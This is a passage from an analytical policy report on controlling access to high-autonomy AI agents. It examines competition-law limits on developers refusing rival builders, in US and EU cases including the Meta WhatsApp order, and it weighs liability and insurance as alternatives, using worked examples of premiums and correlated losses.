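The Cursor case is harder to classify. Preventing distillation protects OpenAI's business, but it can also protect the public, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's concern over Astra was more clearly about safety, since the company rates the model's hacking ability as Critical. But the notice also covered older models that Cursor had been selling for months.

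The option of using an API key further weakens the safety explanation. With their own keys, Cursor's users would have had accounts with OpenAI, so OpenAI could have banned individuals for misuse. Such bans would help against dangerous users but would do less to stop SpaceX from copying outputs if the replies still passed through SpaceX's software. OpenAI's notice therefore seems to reflect distrust of a particular business partner more than a judgment about what Cursor's users might do.

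It is also unclear why OpenAI changed its decision. The company credits technical progress by both teams, which would mean a less drastic remedy than a cutoff was available. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two other possible motives from TechCrunch: OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public, and SpaceX may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. Nobody has confirmed either motive, and the new protections are too vague for outsiders to judge whether they resolve the original concern.

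Outsiders could judge such decisions better if they could compare cases. If a developer refuses a rival's agent because it can send payments without approval, they would need to know whether the developer's own agent can do the same, and whether a customer with the same tools and record but no competing product gets the tier. The safety reason is more believable if the developer treats these cases equally and first tried a milder measure, such as a lower spending limit.

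### How much power developers have

Competition law gives a builder much more protection if the developer has market power. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, they received rights that included shares of revenue and some control or exclusivity, and the developers committed to spending much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

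FTC staff warned in a report that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power, make it costly for developers to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Their last concern resembles that of agent builders, except that here the developers were the ones handing over information.

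The links between these companies have since become more complicated. SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic and Google while competing with both. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX sells access to Claude in Grok Build. SpaceX also supplies computing power to smaller developers, including the startup Reflection, which agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). After three months, either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice.

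Large companies that depend on each other in this way have a reason not to cut each other off, but the 40-person invoice firm or a small security company has nothing comparable to bargain with.

None of the three leading developers clearly has a monopoly, and some builders can switch easily. Market power is more plausible in a narrower market. For example, a penetration-testing firm that needs a model to carry out long authorized attacks without refusing may have only two realistic suppliers. A court would have to decide whether the market includes only those suppliers' models or also the slightly weaker open-weight ones.

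### Refusing a rival under US law

American companies are generally free to choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but courts seldom treat a refusal to deal as improper.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company ended the joint ticket after Highlands rejected a smaller share of the revenue, and then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four seasons. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and customer goodwill without a good business reason.

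In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of liability. It rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon, a telephone company, had given rivals poor access to its network. One reason was that Verizon sold that access only because a separate law required it. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms.

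*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a case about software, is closer to the agent builders' situation. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft gave other software makers technical access to certain features and then withdrew it, which hurt the WordPerfect word processor. A federal appeals court ruled against Novell, WordPerfect's former owner, because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profit in a way that made sense only as a means of harming competition.

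If a developer with a monopoly denied its new high-autonomy tier to the security company, which sells a competing product, the company's case would probably fail. The company never had the tier, so its case would resemble *Trinko*. The case would be stronger if, as in *Aspen*, the developer sold the tier to everyone else at a published price but refused to sell it to this company at that price. The developer could still win by giving a genuine safety reason for the refusal.

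Builders have a better claim if the developer sets conditions on their dealings with its competitors. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), a newspaper refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station, and the Supreme Court found this illegal. A dominant developer that reserved its best tier for builders who dropped rival models would risk a similar ruling, even if it called the condition a security measure.

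### Refusing a rival under EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. In the *Bronner* case (1998), the EU's highest court set a strict test under which refusing to supply a rival is an abuse only if the rival can't do without the product. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court held that this test doesn't apply to a platform that its owner built for outside developers. The owner can still refuse if connecting an app would endanger the platform's security.

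The European Commission is now applying Article 102 to AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that excluded other companies' general-purpose assistants from its WhatsApp business service, which left only Meta AI. The Commission opened an investigation in December. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta readmitted rivals for a fee in March 2026 and offered one month's free access in May. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that this was only the second such temporary order under the current rules, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

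*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", arguing that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, replied that competitors couldn't sustain Meta's fee and that some might have to leave the market before a normal investigation finished. In its full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

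Meta's case was affected by the fact that it had withdrawn access it once gave. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that regulators can prove abuse more easily in that situation than if a company refuses access from the start. Klotz and Rama, who wrote the article, still expect the final case to depend on whether rivals genuinely need WhatsApp. Meta said it would appeal, and the Commission hasn't yet ruled that Meta broke the law.

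The table applies these rules to a developer that denies a high-autonomy tier to a competitor.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How much market power must the developer have? | Monopoly power, usually well over half the market | Dominance, which courts normally presume at 50% and sometimes find at about 40% |
| Must it offer a rival a new tier? | Almost never | Possibly, if rivals can't do without it or the developer built the platform for outsiders |
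| May it withdraw a tier the rival already has? | Usually, unless it sacrifices profit just to harm competition | Yes, but a regulator can prove abuse more easily |
| May it charge a price the rival can't afford? | Usually, if it had no duty to supply the rival in the first place | Not if the price works as a disguised refusal or leaves an efficient rival no margin |
| Does a safety reason help? | A genuine one will usually defeat the claim | Only if the developer shows that the refusal is necessary and proportionate |

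The WhatsApp case is an imperfect precedent for model developers. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, which makes it hard to replace, whereas an agent's users may not care which model it runs on. The Commission would therefore probably find it much harder to show that a model developer is dominant. Meta also based its defence on technical strain, not the danger of a catastrophe.

The case shows that the law is slow even at its fastest. The order came almost eight months after Meta introduced its policy, and the final decision could take until 2029. A small security company that lost access to its main model might go out of business within eight months.

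### Agreements between developers

Developers have much less freedom when they act together than when they act alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty restrict agreements between competitors, even if none of them is dominant. These rules affect two ideas discussed earlier: a common standard for identity checks and a shared list of banned customers.

The US Supreme Court allowed something like the second idea in 1925. Cement makers had exchanged information about builders who were tricking them into delivering more cement than their contracts covered. The Court found this lawful because the companies shared facts to protect themselves from fraud and hadn't agreed on what to do with the information. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI that an owner had used its model for an attack, and let OpenAI decide what to do.

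An agreement among all developers to refuse any customer that one of them bans is far riskier. Lawyers call this a group boycott. Such an agreement would also shut out more honest customers by mistake. Suppose three developers each wrongly ban 2% of honest customers, their mistakes are unrelated, and every customer applies to all three. If every ban applied at all three developers, almost 6% of honest customers would be shut out completely, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 if each developer decided separately.

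A common standard can also exclude competitors. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer sued, claiming that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. A shared identity or safety standard for agents could lead to a similar complaint if developers wrote the tests and also sold competing agents.

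Safety is not a complete defense under antitrust law. American engineers agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because it amounted to claiming that competition was harmful. Developers would be in a similar position if they agreed on a minimum price for high-autonomy access to discourage careless users. They would face less legal risk if they agreed only on what evidence to request, and each set its own prices and made its own admission decisions.

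Several laws offer models for an exemption. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an express antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The law has an expiry date and briefly lapsed in October 2025, so developers couldn't safely build a permanent system on it. The exemption also doesn't cover agreements about whom to serve. Another US law lets standards organizations limit their antitrust damages, but it doesn't automatically protect participating companies. In the EU, an agreement between competitors can be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, its restrictions are necessary, and real competition remains.

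A law for agents could copy the 2015 Act and exempt the exchange of evidence about attacks, stolen keys and banned owners from competition law. It should probably still leave each developer to decide individually whom to admit. A broader exemption would make evasion harder, but it would also take away an honest builder's main remedy for a wrongful refusal, going to another supplier.

### Designs that would answer the objection

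The simplest safeguard is to publish the admission criteria and apply them to everyone. A specific criterion such as "has a person who can stop the agent within ten minutes" leaves less room for favoritism than a broad one such as the "risk considerations" OpenAI lists for Daybreak. Developers can publish such criteria and still keep the patterns that trigger an investigation secret.

The developer's own agents should meet the same criteria. If an outside coding agent needs a spending limit and a record of its actions before it can run for 12 hours, Codex or Claude Code should need them too. A developer knows its own agent much better than anyone else's, which may justify a quicker review, but it can still write down the evidence and let an auditor compare it with the evidence for the outside agent.

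Comparing approval rates would be less informative. Suppose a developer approves 90% of ordinary applicants but only three of five rivals. Even if it treated everyone alike, it would by chance approve three or fewer of the five about one time in 12. An auditor would therefore have to read the individual decisions.

To protect builders' business information, the developer could keep identity forms and attestations away from its product teams and log who opens them. Amazon made a similar commitment to the European Commission in 2022, agreeing not to use the private data of sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business. A log helps only if an outsider checks it, and an employee who moves to a product team may still remember what she read.

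An appeal would need a deadline and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision. The developer could promise to keep an existing agent running during the appeal unless there are signs of an attack. Cursor had 11 weeks' notice and a contract negotiated for a large customer, while Windsurf reportedly had less than five days. A standard minimum notice period of perhaps 60 days for commercial decisions would give a small builder time to test another model. A developer that wanted to cut off a customer sooner would have to give a safety reason, which the appeal could examine.

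Finally, an independent body could decide the disputed cases. It would determine only whether the applicant meets the published criteria and would not set them. Developers could fund it through a fixed fee but shouldn't control it, or it would have the same weakness as the gas association. Its staff would need to understand hacking tools and be able to keep applicants' secrets. In an emergency, the developer could suspend an agent immediately, and the body could review the suspension within a few days.

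The invoice firm would rarely need such a body, because it doesn't compete with any developer. The body could start with the few dozen builders that sell agents similar to a developer's own and want access to that developer's most powerful tier. Developers would resist even that, since they might have to admit a customer they distrust and then be blamed if that customer's agent attacked someone.

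## Liability and insurance instead of developer controls

Developers could stop deciding who may run an agent, and the law could instead hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Developers would then have less to dispute with the builders who compete with them, and the liable party would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. For most agents, that party is the deployer. The invoice firm's programmer could cap the agent's total nightly payments with an afternoon's work. The developer would first have to find out that the firm runs an agent and how much it normally owes its suppliers.

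But the invoice firm's most likely accident is that its agent pays the wrong accounts. The firm would lose its own money, and it still has no nightly limit. Liability adds nothing when the deployer already bears the full loss, so it matters mainly when an agent harms somebody else.

### When liability works better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. He was writing about public regulators, but a developer that sets conditions for its customers is in a similar position. The table applies his factors to the two example companies.

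| Liability works better if | Invoice firm | Security company |
|---|---|---|
| The business knows more about the risk than the rule-maker | Yes, it knows its suppliers, tools and limits | Partly; the developer knows more about the model's hacking ability |
| The business could pay for all the harm | Usually | Not if its agent shut down a hospital or a power company |
| Victims would sue | Probably, since suppliers know whom they deal with | Less likely, since a victim may never learn whose agent broke in |
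| Lawsuits cost less to administer than rules | Probably, with thousands of firms and few accidents | Unclear, with few companies and possibly enormous accidents |

Liability therefore suits the invoice firm much better than the security company, and it would hardly deter a front for criminals.

Even an honest deployer won't know about every flaw in its agent. The invoice firm can test whether its agent detects an altered account number, but it probably won't discover that the model follows a new kind of hidden instruction one time in fifty. The developer is better placed to find that flaw, and only the developer can retrain the model.

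### A firm that can't pay for the harm

Suppose the invoice agent also emails suppliers, and an attacker could use it to send them malicious software. Each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that costs the suppliers $50 million. The firm has assets of $5 million. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would halve the risk.

The safeguard costs $200,000 and cuts the expected harm from $500,000 a year to $250,000, so society comes out ahead. But the firm can't lose more than its $5 million, so its own expected loss falls only from $50,000 to $25,000, and it won't spend $200,000 to save $25,000.

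Compulsory insurance can reverse this choice. If the law required the firm to insure against the full $50 million, a premium that exactly matched the risk would be $500,000 without the safeguard and $250,000 with it, so the firm would buy the safeguard.

This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard exists and takes at least $200,000 off the premium for it. The required cover must also be large. With $10 million of cover, the safeguard would save the firm $50,000 in premiums and $25,000 in its own expected losses, so the firm would decline again. The firm would break even only at $35 million of cover.

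Even with the safeguard, the firm would pay $450,000 a year, or 9% of its assets. It would probably stop letting the agent send emails, which would be the right decision unless the emails were worth at least that much to it.

### Who pays under current law

Deployers are already liable for some of what their systems do. Air Canada, for example, had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had invented (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the report that recounts this case, is the most detailed plan for insuring agents. Its co-authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its lead author works for AIUC, which sells such insurance. According to the report, US courts in negligence cases weigh the cost of a further precaution against its benefit. A deployer that skipped a cheap precaution, such as a nightly limit, would have trouble defending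 itself.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it now includes AI and other software, and covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Victims also gain access to evidence, and courts can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the company rebuts the presumption, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. These rules on proof matter for agents because a victim usually can't see the prompts or logs.

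The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. They may start late in some countries, since only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) would do little for the invoice firm's suppliers because it compensates people rather than companies and doesn't cover purely financial losses. A supplier that the agent failed to pay would have to rely on its contract or on national fault rules, which the directive leaves in place. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

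In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 regulates transparency and, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, doesn't focus on making developers pay for harm.

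Contracts often determine who pays before any of these laws matter. Software companies usually sell their products as is and disclaim all liability, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that AI vendors' liability caps shift risk to deployers, who pass it on to consumers.

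Suppose the developer's contract caps its liability at the customer's fees for the past year, and the invoice firm pays $6,000 a year. If a fault in the model caused nearly $200,000 in mistaken payments, the firm could recover at most $6,000. Leaving the loss with the firm makes sense if a nightly limit would have prevented it, but much less sense if the model began misreading account numbers after an update. The firm couldn't repair the model itself, and the developer would have little financial reason to fix it quickly.

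Strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm regardless of fault, could leave people worse off even if it reduced accidents. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance, and that companies pass the cost of a second layer of coverage on to customers through higher prices.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

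Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers might have had to pay for harm it caused. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The clauses' definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", so it probably includes agents.

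More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Approved exclusions aren't necessarily in use. AIG, for example, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) wrote in November that the exclusions were spreading and warned insurance brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked.

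These clauses would change little for the invoice firm, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover money that a company sends to the wrong account. A cyber policy is more relevant. In August, most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access that the company deliberately gave it. If an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. Forty mistaken payments could fall into that category, so the firm may have no insurance for the accident its agent is most likely to cause.

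A few specialist insurers cover AI failures explicitly, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that one of them, Armilla, tests models before covering them and declines anything related to medical diagnosis. It also describes a real estate company that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

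Public information about prices is scarce. Trout and colleagues call the specialist products expensive and often narrow. They cite a survey in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover, but this measures demand, not what insurers charge.

Developers also have trouble finding enough insurance. According to CSIS, OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million in coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

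### Pricing the invoice agent

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for premiums. An insurer would estimate how much an incident would cost, how likely one is and how heavily the customer uses its agent. It would then adjust the result for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, and add a profit margin.

Suppose a version of the invoice agent has a 3% chance of an incident each year, at an average cost of $100,000, for an expected annual loss of $3,000. The insurer adds 50% because nobody approves payments and there is no nightly limit, then 20% for losses that might hit many customers together. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $6,000. If the firm's bank limits the agent to $25,000 a day, the average incident might cost $20,000. Without the 50% surcharge, the premium would then be $800, saving the firm $5,200 a year for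 an afternoon's work.

Past claims are a poor guide to these numbers because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues suggest instead hiring testers to attack the agent, which shows how bad an incident could get, and running trials under normal conditions, which show how often it fails. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly studies how to turn records of an agent's behavior, its setting and its customers' exposure into the loss estimates that an insurer needs.

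Trout and colleagues also want insurers to ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and ideally how often reviewers override it. The override rate is especially useful because if a recruiter's staff approved all 600 recommended rejections, an insurer should doubt that anyone read them. Insurers also need logs of tool calls, since otherwise they often can't tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

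This is mostly a plan for what insurers should do. Insurers' current practice seems to vary, and there is little evidence that they generally insist on approval steps. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. AIUC uses the certification described earlier.

A careful assessment of a small customer may also cost the insurer too much. If an expert charges $200 an hour, four hours of checking would use up the $800 premium. An insurer would be tempted to send the invoice firm a short questionnaire and charge it the same as other firms of its size.

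### Whether cyber insurers improved security

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would reward good security as they reward sprinkler systems. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this largely failed. Most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, because checking its security properly is difficult and expensive. A company that improves its security therefore may not pay less.

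Insurers sometimes require specific controls, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity with something in addition to a password. But a company can truthfully answer that it uses this control and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about incidents, because victims could use it to sue the insurers' customers. They conclude that only rules imposed in advance are likely to change much.

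Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) more than 20% below the market's. They argue that mandatory controls and advice to customers explain part of the gap. They also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the whole economy.

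Neither figure is conclusive. The best quarter will be below average in any ranking, and an insurer can get a low loss ratio by charging more or choosing safer customers. The insured German companies may also have been more careful to begin with. A fairer test would compare similar companies before and after their insurer imposed a requirement.

Anesthesiology is a more encouraging precedent. Malpractice premiums for American anesthesiologists rose in the 1970s, and the doctors and their insurers later responded by studying past claims together. Insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment probably helped too. Lessons from old claims also stayed useful because anesthesiologists did broadly similar work from year to year, which is much less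 true of agents.

The cyber evidence suggests that insurers can spread a simple control that they can check cheaply, such as a daily limit confirmed by a bank. "Meaningful human oversight" doesn't fit this description. Insurers will also need different controls from the ones they know. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI.

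Insurance can even make customers less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem called *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than offset this under some conditions, but finds much less potential to do so for small risks than for catastrophes. So even by this supporter's account, insurers would probably do little to make the invoice agent safer.

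Voluntary insurance also offers nothing to a deployer that expects to avoid paying for harm it causes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues more generally that insurance without liability likely won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

### Correlated losses, catastrophes and slow courts

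Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms like the invoice firm, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so $26 million would almost always be enough. If one faulty model update could cause all the accidents at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $2 billion. The average loss is $20 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

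This worry is realistic because three developers supply over 80% of the enterprise market for models. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Thousands of simultaneous claims from the same upstream failure would be harder to absorb.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. This protects insurers from a risk that no single deployer can control, but it would leave the deployer without insurance for these losses and, under a typical liability cap, with little claim against the developer. The deployer would then bear most of a loss that the developer, not the deployer, could have prevented. Under the principle that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for it, the developer should pay for this kind of loss.

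Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the one for nuclear accidents. In a 2025 article, Trout favors requiring a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from an insurer they own together, which would have the expertise and the motive to inspect them.

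A backstop pays victims but doesn't by itself prevent harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster exceeds a company's assets and insurance, further damage costs the company nothing. The article suggests punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that might easily have been a catastrophe, but that would help only if such an accident happened before a catastrophe did.

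Courts are also slow compared with the pace at which agents improve. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, while lawsuits can take years. If that rate held, by the end of a two-year case new agents could handle tasks 64 times as long as the agent at issue could. The ruling could still establish that a missing spending limit is negligent, since that principle doesn't depend on the model, but it would be much less useful for deciding which new safeguards a deployer needs.

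### Combining insurance with developer controls

Insurers' biggest problem is that they can't see what customers' agents do. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers help by sharing data on which tools an agent calls, how often it takes high-impact actions, whether the customer has turned off content filters and whether human approval steps work as intended. Similar arrangements with cloud companies made it profitable for cyber insurers to write smaller policies. If an automated report replaced the four hours of expert checking, an insurer could afford to assess the invoice firm individually.

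Many customers would object, as they did to 30-day retention. An insurer could use the data to raise a premium or refuse a claim. A developer could reduce these objections by sharing only totals, such as the number of payments per night, and only for customers who ask for the discount. The insurer would still need the bank to confirm any daily limit.

A second type of hybrid rewards safeguards with less liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests easing the rules for demonstrably safer technology. But the reward can be too large. A deployer with complete immunity would gain nothing from safeguards beyond those its certificate required, even very cheap ones. Trout and colleagues also reject blanket immunity in exchange for certification, and California dropped that idea from SB 813. A milder reward would be for courts to presume that a deployer with approved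 safeguards was careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

Developers could also accept more liability for customers who use certain safeguards. Microsoft has done this for copyright since 2023, promising to defend customers against claims over its models' outputs if they keep its filters on. A developer could promise to refund mistaken payments caused by its model, up to $25,000 a night, for customers whose banks enforce that limit. The limit would keep the developer's exposure manageable, and the promise would give it a reason to fix faults quickly. The developer and the customer would still argue about whether the model or the customer's software caused a particular mistake.

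The case for mixing the two approaches goes back to Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). In the model, using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about each business's risk, and businesses that may escape a lawsuit or can't pay for the harm take too little care. A developer could set a modest minimum, such as a default spending limit, and rely on liability and insurance premiums to give deployers a reason to do more.

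The developer could require the security company to show proof of insurance before granting it the highest access tier. An insurer with $50 million at stake would have a strong reason to inspect the company's agent. But a small honest firm might not find a policy at any price, and criminals could buy one and attack anyway. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control criminal misuse, so the developer would still have to check who its customer is.
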